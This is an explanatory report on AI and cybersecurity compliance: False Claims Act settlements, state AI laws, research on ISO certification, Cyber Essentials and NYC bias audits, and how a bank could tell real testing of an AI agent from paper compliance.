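| Company | Payment | Main allegation | Who raised it | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon and Nightwing, 2025 | $8.4 million | No security plan for a system used on 29 contracts and subcontracts | A former director of engineering | $1,512,000 (18%) |
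| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, 2025 | $875,000 | No antivirus tools in a laboratory doing cyber-defence research; a false security score | Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team | $201,250 (23%) |
| LOGZONE, 2026 | $507,144 | Missing security controls on two Navy contracts | Government assessors | None announced |
| Honeywell Aerospace, 2026 | $2,042,519 | Two networks that fell short of SP 800-171 | A whistleblower | $375,823 (18%) |

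The Georgia Tech case partly concerned a score of 98 out of 110 that supposedly covered the whole campus. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the campus had no single IT system, and the score described a "fictitious" environment rather than any system that would hold defence information. Georgia Tech denied the allegations and said the government had mischaracterised its commitment to security (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025)). None of the four settlements established liability.

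LOGZONE had given itself a perfect score of 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors gave it −170, only 33 points above the lowest possible score, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* reports. The outside assessment revealed what a whistleblower would otherwise have had to report, so suspending CMMC's outside assessments may also reduce the number of fraud cases.

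The Raytheon case is a warning to buyers of AI companies. Nightwing acquired the business in 2024 but still joined the settlement over conduct that allegedly ended in 2021 (U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*).

Honeywell's case shows that a settlement can be less than triple damages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with the company treats $972,628 as restitution, and the total payment is exactly 2.1 times that amount. Honeywell also paid $350,000 towards the legal costs of the whistleblower, who had filed her lawsuit in March 2022, more than four years before the settlement. The agreement leaves federal agencies free to suspend or debar Honeywell, which could cost a defence contractor far more than $2 million.

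The government doesn't need a data breach to bring such a case. Brenna Jenny, the Justice Department official in charge of False Claims Act cases, said in January 2026 that cyber-fraud cases are "premised on misrepresentations" (ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working*). The government could therefore act on a false AI testing certificate before anyone received bad advice from the system. But the Act doesn't apply to a supplier that truthfully reports terrible test results, so a company can reduce its exposure by testing more or, at lower cost, by certifying less.

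### No public case on AI terms yet

No public settlement appears to concern a false statement about an AI safety term. Gibson Dunn's list of settlements from the first half of 2026 includes none, but it covers only settlements of $2 million or more, which excludes smaller ones such as LOGZONE.

In the closest match on that list, an asphalt case, two companies agreed to pay $30 million over allegations that for more than a decade they skipped required tests on federally funded roads in Ohio and submitted data copied from earlier reports. An AI supplier could similarly put a new version number on an old test report.

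Fina and Suzor (2025), in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, expect AI cases to follow as federal contracts grow. They cite a rise in the potential value of federal AI contracts from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Both are whistleblower lawyers who would benefit from such cases, but their prediction is reasonable. Whistleblower lawsuits begin under seal and often stay sealed for years. If somebody sued over an AI certification in 2025 and the case took as long as Honeywell's, the public might not learn of it until 2029.

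### When the threat deters

Suppose a company can save $400,000 by skipping tests and certifying that it ran them. The government pays $3 million relying on those certificates, so triple damages would be $9 million. On average, the company gains from cheating if its chance of having to pay those damages is below $400,000 ÷ $9 million, or about 4.4%.

This calculation assumes that the government loses the full $3 million, that it recovers triple that amount in full, and that the company cares only about its average cost. It leaves out penalties, legal fees, lost business and the years before payment. Changing these assumptions can change the result substantially.

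| Assumption | Cost if caught | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Full triple damages | $9 million | 4.4% |
| Triple damages, plus $3 million in lost profit from a ban on federal work | $12 million | 3.3% |
| A settlement at 2.1 times the loss, as in Honeywell's case | $6.3 million | 6.3% |
| The company has only $2 million | $2 million | 20% |
| The untested product still had value, so the loss is $500,000, settled at 2.1 times | $1.05 million | 38% |

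The last row may be the most realistic for an AI agent that mostly works. The government would argue that it paid for a tested agent and received an untested one, while the supplier would point to the agent's thousands of correct answers.

The chance of having to pay is probably low. The Justice Department reached seven cybersecurity settlements in 2025, according to Hogan Lovells. At that pace, there would be 42 over six years, the usual time limit for bringing a case. For the chance to reach 4.4%, no more than about 950 companies could have knowingly made false claims, or 1.2% of the 80,000 that the Pentagon expected to need outside assessments. Many contractors doubt their own scores, so the real number may well be higher, though some may have reported wrong scores by mistake.

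The risk also varies between companies. It is much higher than 4.4% for a company with a frustrated engineer and a written warning in its files. A company is safer from a lawsuit if nobody looks at the test results, which unfortunately gives it a reason not to look. The Justice Department partly offsets this incentive by accepting lower multiples of damages from companies that report their own misconduct and cooperate. An agency can do more by repeating some of the supplier's tests, because a cheating company would then face a real chance of discovery every quarter.

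### Liability without a contract

A framework can also matter in a lawsuit by someone who never signed anything. The man in the earlier example gave up his medical benefits after the agent told him the wrong income limit, and he ended up in hospital. He could sue the supplier for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. His lawyer might point out that the supplier had not tested the agent on income limits, although the NIST AI RMF recommends testing. The supplier could use its records of following the framework in its defence.

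A court would treat the framework as evidence of reasonable care, but a company that followed it could still lose. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could reach the same conclusion about AI companies if they all test too little.

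People who lose only money have a harder time suing for negligence, because many American courts restrict claims for purely financial losses. There are some exceptions for claims against businesses that supply information for others to rely on. A pensioner who files late because of the agent would need one of those exceptions to apply.

Deception law applies to what a company tells the public. If the supplier claims on its website that it follows the NIST AI RMF but doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general could act even without a contract. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had put its accuracy on general text at 53%. A company can avoid this risk by making no public claims, but California's SB 53 removes that option for the largest developers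 by requiring them to publish their frameworks.

### State laws that reward following a framework

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The law would have given the NIST AI RMF more weight than any other American statute described here. Businesses that used AI for important decisions would have had to take reasonable care, and they could have demonstrated this with a risk management programme consistent with the framework (Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026)). The law would also have offered the defence against enforcement mentioned earlier.

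The replacement law starts in January 2027 unless a court delays it. It drops the risk programmes and the defences, and requires businesses to tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them. Businesses must explain an adverse decision within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes an exception for language systems that only provide information, which probably covers the benefits agent.

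Texas still has a defence that mentions NIST, but lawyers disagree about its scope. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* describes it as protecting any company that substantially complies with NIST's framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes it more narrowly, as protecting a company that discovers its own violation.

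The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* supports the narrow reading. A defendant is not liable if it "discovers a violation" in one of several ways, such as feedback, testing or an internal review. The bill mentions a framework only as a condition for using the internal review route. That condition refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework, so a company relying on an old version could lose the protection when NIST publishes a new one.

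The defence would rarely help the example supplier, because most of the Texas law's prohibitions on private companies concern intentional conduct, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging self-harm. An honest mistake about a filing date would not violate any of them. Only the attorney general can sue, and a company normally has 60 days to fix a violation first. If it doesn't, penalties range from $10,000 for a curable violation to $200,000 for an incurable one, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

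Some proposed laws would go further. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes a Washington State bill, HB 2157, that would presume a company complies if it follows the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. The easiest proof would be a certificate or the Playbook file that Baker McKenzie's *The growing importance of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* recommends. A company could produce either without testing the system that caused the harm.

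Colorado's old law and the Washington bill therefore mostly reward companies for producing documents. The Texas testing route does more to change what companies do, because a company has to look for a violation and find one to qualify, but the defence itself doesn't require the company to fix what it finds. A better defence would protect a company only if it had tested the version of the system that caused the harm and acted on the results.

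Colorado's new approach avoids this problem by giving companies less reason to produce documents as a legal defence. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes the change as a move from "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks" to "bright-line rules". A person who never receives an explanation of a decision can complain to the attorney general without reading a risk assessment. But an explanation arrives after the decision, while a good risk assessment might have prevented a wrong one.

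## Telling changed practice from paperwork

A supplier can have every document that its customers, funder and insurer require and still release an AI agent that nobody has tested. Paper compliance means having the required documents or certificate without the practice they describe. It can happen without anyone lying. For example, a chief executive can sign a sensible testing policy that the company's engineers never read.

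A bank buying the benefits agent mainly needs to know whether the supplier tests it. Someone studying whether contracts improve safety also needs to know whether the supplier would have run the same tests without the contract. Research on older standards has examined both questions, with mixed results.

### How documents take the place of practice

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, gave the best-known account of the problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that as audits spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and public services, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control instead of its work. Organisations responded by producing whatever evidence an auditor could check.

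Power described two ways this goes wrong. In "decoupling", a few people handle the audit while everyone else works as before. At the example supplier, the finance director might keep an AI risk register that no engineer reads. In "colonisation", the audit does change the work, but it pushes people towards whatever is easy to audit. The engineers might spend so long writing up their tests that they run fewer of them.

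The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without saying what a fair employer had to do. Employers created anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that these became symbols of compliance, and that judges came to accept them as evidence of fair treatment without looking closely at whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped to shape the law that bound them, though many of the personnel managers involved probably believed in these measures.

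The same thing could easily happen with the NIST AI RMF, which leaves companies to decide what counts as following it. If most of them settle on a risk register and an annual review, a court or legislature may come to treat those documents as reasonable care.

There is also a good case that requiring paperwork can change practice. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) points out that older environmental rules told firms which equipment to install or how much they could emit, but mostly ignored how firms managed themselves. A requirement to write a plan makes someone examine that management. For example, a manager who has to record who can stop a model release may discover that nobody can.

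Paperwork can also help employees who already wanted to do the work get it done. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) gives two examples from interviews about Cyber Essentials, a British security certificate. An employee of a large business said that without the scheme, nobody would have monitored 500 to 600 computers that were near the end of their working lives. An employee of a charity no longer had to ask permission or hold extra meetings before making security changes, because the certificate's criteria required those changes. These are anecdotes from people who agreed to be interviewed, but Power's theory alone would not predict them.

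### What certificates did for quality and pollution

Studies of voluntary standards face the same selection problem as insurers' claims data, because well-run companies are more likely to seek a certificate.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. They estimated how likely each company was to adopt the standard in a given year, then compared adopters with similar companies that had not adopted it. The predictors, listed in their online appendix, included each company's injury rates and costs in the two previous years, so an adopter with a good safety record was less likely to be compared with a company that had a bad one.

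Levine and Toffel found in a 2008 working paper that adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and that sales, employment, payroll and average pay grew faster at the adopters that survived. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. A company whose owner plans to close it next year won't pay for an ISO 9001 audit, and researchers couldn't detect that plan from data on past injuries. Faster sales growth is weak evidence of better practice, because many customers buy only from certified companies. The injury results are stronger evidence, since a company can't reduce injuries by showing customers a certificate. The effect on injuries was small, though ISO 9001 is not a safety standard.

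ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, allows a more direct test because American factories have to report their pollution. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) analysed more than 3,000 facilities regulated as major sources under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held after they controlled for each facility's past emissions and compliance record, and they also tried to correct for the link between a facility's performance and its decision to certify. Their related study of about 3,700 facilities, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government rules.

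Other researchers found no benefit. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists four studies published between 2005 and 2015 that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance. One likely reason is that certified companies implement the standard in very different ways. Yin and Schmeidler surveyed all American certificate holders and found wide variation in implementation, which affected the companies' environmental results.

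Aravind and Christmann (2011) measured this variation directly. Facilities that had implemented the standard well performed better than uncertified ones. Certified facilities as a whole showed no statistically significant advantage, and neither did those that had implemented the standard poorly. Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains that poor implementation meant a facility had put little time or money into maintaining and updating its system.

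Suppose half of all certified plants follow the standard and cut their pollution by 10%, while the other half file the paperwork and cut nothing. The average cut is 5%, which a study of 3,000 plants might detect but a study of 100 might miss. A buyer who relies on the certificate still has an even chance of choosing a plant that changed nothing.

Aravind and Christmann's comparison has its own selection problem, because a plant that implements a standard carefully is probably careful in other ways. One remedy is an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a plant certifies but has no other influence on its pollution. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) used this method in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance* to study toxic releases from American makers of transport equipment. They concluded that encouraging certification might reduce pollution at large firms.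 The method is reliable only if the chosen factor meets both conditions, and such factors are hard to find.

These studies suggest that a management standard can modestly change practice at some of the companies that adopt it, but they offer little support for using the certificate alone to identify those companies. ISO/IEC 42001 is the same kind of standard, so a bank should expect similar results from it.

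### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

Cyber Essentials is much more specific than a management standard. It requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can use which accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a company completes a questionnaire and an outside body verifies the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds technical tests. Both certificates last a year.

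Since 2014 the British government has required a Cyber Essentials certificate, or proof of equivalent controls, for some of its contracts. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025) gives the example of a contact centre that advises the public and holds their names and National Insurance numbers. The rule would probably cover the benefits agent if a British department bought it. The certificate would provide no evidence about filing dates, because the scheme does not assess a supplier's products and a supplier can limit certification to part of the company.

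The controls themselves appear to work. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study in which the controls dealt with 99% of 200 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet. A later study of 20 small and medium-sized companies found 137 weaknesses. The controls dealt with 69% of them fully and another 29% partly. Neither study could show whether the certificate made companies adopt the controls.

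Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. Government contracts were the main reason 35% of holders first got certified, so the requirement did produce certificates. But when holders rated how fully they would have adopted each control anyway, the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10.

If those ratings were accurate, the scheme would have changed very little. Pye Tait Consulting suspected that holders were overconfident. This is plausible, since several interviewees said certification had revealed weaknesses they had not known about. The survey can't settle the matter because certification bodies sent out many of the invitations, only 6% of the uncertified organisations reached by telephone took part, and the evaluators could not match the two groups in detail.

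In the survey, 53 organisations had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The UK government warns its buyers that an ISO/IEC 27001 audit is unlikely to test those controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that an organisation can run a certified security system without some basic protections, which is useful to know when drafting an AI requirement.

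Officials prefer to quote a different figure, that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. In October 2024 a minister cited it as the reason "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. Anne W explains in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification.

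The figure doesn't prove that certification prevents attacks, because it could arise simply from careful companies being more likely to get certified. Suppose careful companies have a 0.5% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones a 10% chance, and that certification changes neither. If every certified company is careful and 60% of uncertified companies are careless, 0.5% of certified companies and 6.2% of uncertified ones would claim each year. Certified companies would then be 92% less likely to claim.

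The two groups may also use their insurance differently. The free policy pays up to £25,000 and covers only organisations with a turnover below £20 million. Some certified companies have better cover elsewhere and may claim on that instead. An uncertified company may have paid for similar cover because it expected trouble. Neither Anne W nor Pye Tait Consulting gives the number of policies or claims behind the percentages.

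The figure's history is another reason for doubt. It was 60% in the NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022), 80% a year later and 92% in 2024. This means that for every 100 claims from uncertified companies, claims from the same number of certified companies fell from 40 to eight. The scheme's details changed, but Anne W writes that the basic set of controls has stayed the same since 2014. A change in who held the insurance, or in who claimed on it, could explain the fall at least as well as a fivefold improvement in the controls.

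Cyber Essentials may still have an effect, and Britain now has a good opportunity to measure it. In November 2026 the government cut the price of certification by 75% for small and medium-sized businesses. It also let more than 230 companies refer their smaller suppliers for free certification, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). If companies refer more suppliers than the programme can take at once, the government could choose the first group by lottery and, a year later, compare attacks on that group with attacks on the rest.

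For now, the government mostly counts Cyber Essentials certificates. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that it issued a record 61,430 in the year to June 2026. The article also reports a government finding that none of that year's applicants sought a certificate because a customer had asked for one. That is hard to reconcile with Pye Tait Consulting's survey, in which certificate holders said a third of their recent contracts had required one.

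### Bias audits in New York

Evidence on AI requirements is newer and covers documents more than conduct. New York City's Local Law 144 is compulsory, unlike the frameworks that buyers write into contracts, but outsiders have been able to count the documents employers produce under it. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote have had to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

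The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply with the audit requirement.

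For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates for 13 (3.3%). These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. An employer with no audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it. The study calls this "null compliance". *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months.

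Nearly all the audits that the students found had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a poor result also had a strong reason to decide that the law didn't cover its tool. Readers of the published audits can't tell these explanations apart.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules specify what the audits must report, but not how the auditor gets access to the tool or interprets the evidence. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, reviewed audits under the law and found problems including unreliable data and the choice of metrics. They work for a company that sells software for these audits, so they know the subject well but also benefit from demand for better audits.

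Employers have had little to fear from New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A list of employers that changed or dropped a tool after an audit would be much better evidence of the law's effect, but employers do not have to publish that information.

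### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models and protecting the weights. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

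Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The other five companies each scored at most two-thirds, which limits the average to 21%, so only the lower figure fits the paper's other results.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it would score zero. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, but many of them made no models that produce either. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, but they already had commercial reasons to advertise that.

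Some of the commitments were also too vague to score reliably. Under one, companies commit "generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and disagreed on 117 of 480 decisions, and Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the wording. They recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether it changed how they acted. Without such reports, the scores measure how much companies disclosed, as did the study of supplier FactSheets described earlier.

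### Judging one case

To judge one supplier, a buyer can pick a single requirement and ask what would be different if the supplier ignored it. For some requirements, nothing would be. If the contract requires an AI policy, for example, the supplier can write one and never look at it again, and the supplier's AI agent will give the same answers as before. Such a requirement can hardly change practice, and the buyer would do better to replace it than to check whether the supplier meets it.

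Suppose the bank's contract requires the supplier to test each new version of the agent on 300 new questions and to hold back any version that makes a material error. The supplier released six versions last year and sends the bank six signed forms, each recording 300 correct answers. A supplier that had run no tests could produce the same forms in an hour, so the bank looks for evidence that would be harder to fake.

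| Evidence | What proper testing would leave behind | What the bank finds |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | Probably at least one version that the manager held back | None |
| Release dates | More than six working days between finishing and releasing a version, with one person marking | Two days on average |
| Money spent | 300 hours of marking, or $18,000 at $60 an hour | 40 hours, or $2,400 |
| Incidents | Later tests that include questions about past errors | 12 errors in the log, and no test question about any of them |

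The perfect record should worry the bank more than a failure would. An agent that fails on 0.5% of questions would pass six such tests in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts, while one that fails on 0.1% would pass all six about 17% of the time. Either the agent is very good or the tests are weak. The bank can check by marking 300 live answers itself. If it finds three material errors, the six perfect results become very hard to believe.

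The time and money both seem too little for the marking the supplier claims to have done. At ten minutes each, 40 hours is enough to mark 240 answers, but the supplier claims to have marked 1,800. There may be an innocent explanation, such as using a language model to do most of the marking. The bank should ask about this before it accuses anyone. If the supplier did use a model, the bank should then ask which answers a person checked and how often that person disagreed with the model.

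Incident logs need more careful reading, because a short log can mean that the supplier missed errors. If the agent gives 200,000 answers a year and 0.1% contain a material error, there are 200 errors, so a log with 12 entries leaves out most of them. A supplier that starts looking properly will log more incidents, and a bank that treats every increase as a failure will discourage its suppliers from looking. The bank can learn more by choosing one entry, such as a wrong filing date, and tracing what happened next. Somebody should have corrected the rules database, added a question about the date to the next test and checked whether other dates were wrong.

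Now suppose the bank finds an email from May in which the manager refused a version, and a complaint from the benefits agency about the nine-day delay that followed. These are better evidence than all six forms, because the supplier did not write them for a reviewer and the refusal lost it some goodwill with its largest customer.

Even this would not prove that the bank's contract made the difference, because the supplier may always have tested its agent. The bank can compare the year before it signed with the year after. If the supplier already paid for 300 hours of marking in the earlier year, the contract mostly recorded an existing practice, though the bank still gets a well-tested agent. If the supplier paid for none until the month the contract took effect, the contract probably changed the supplier's practice. The bank should still ask about other causes, such as a new head of engineering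 or a demand from the insurer.
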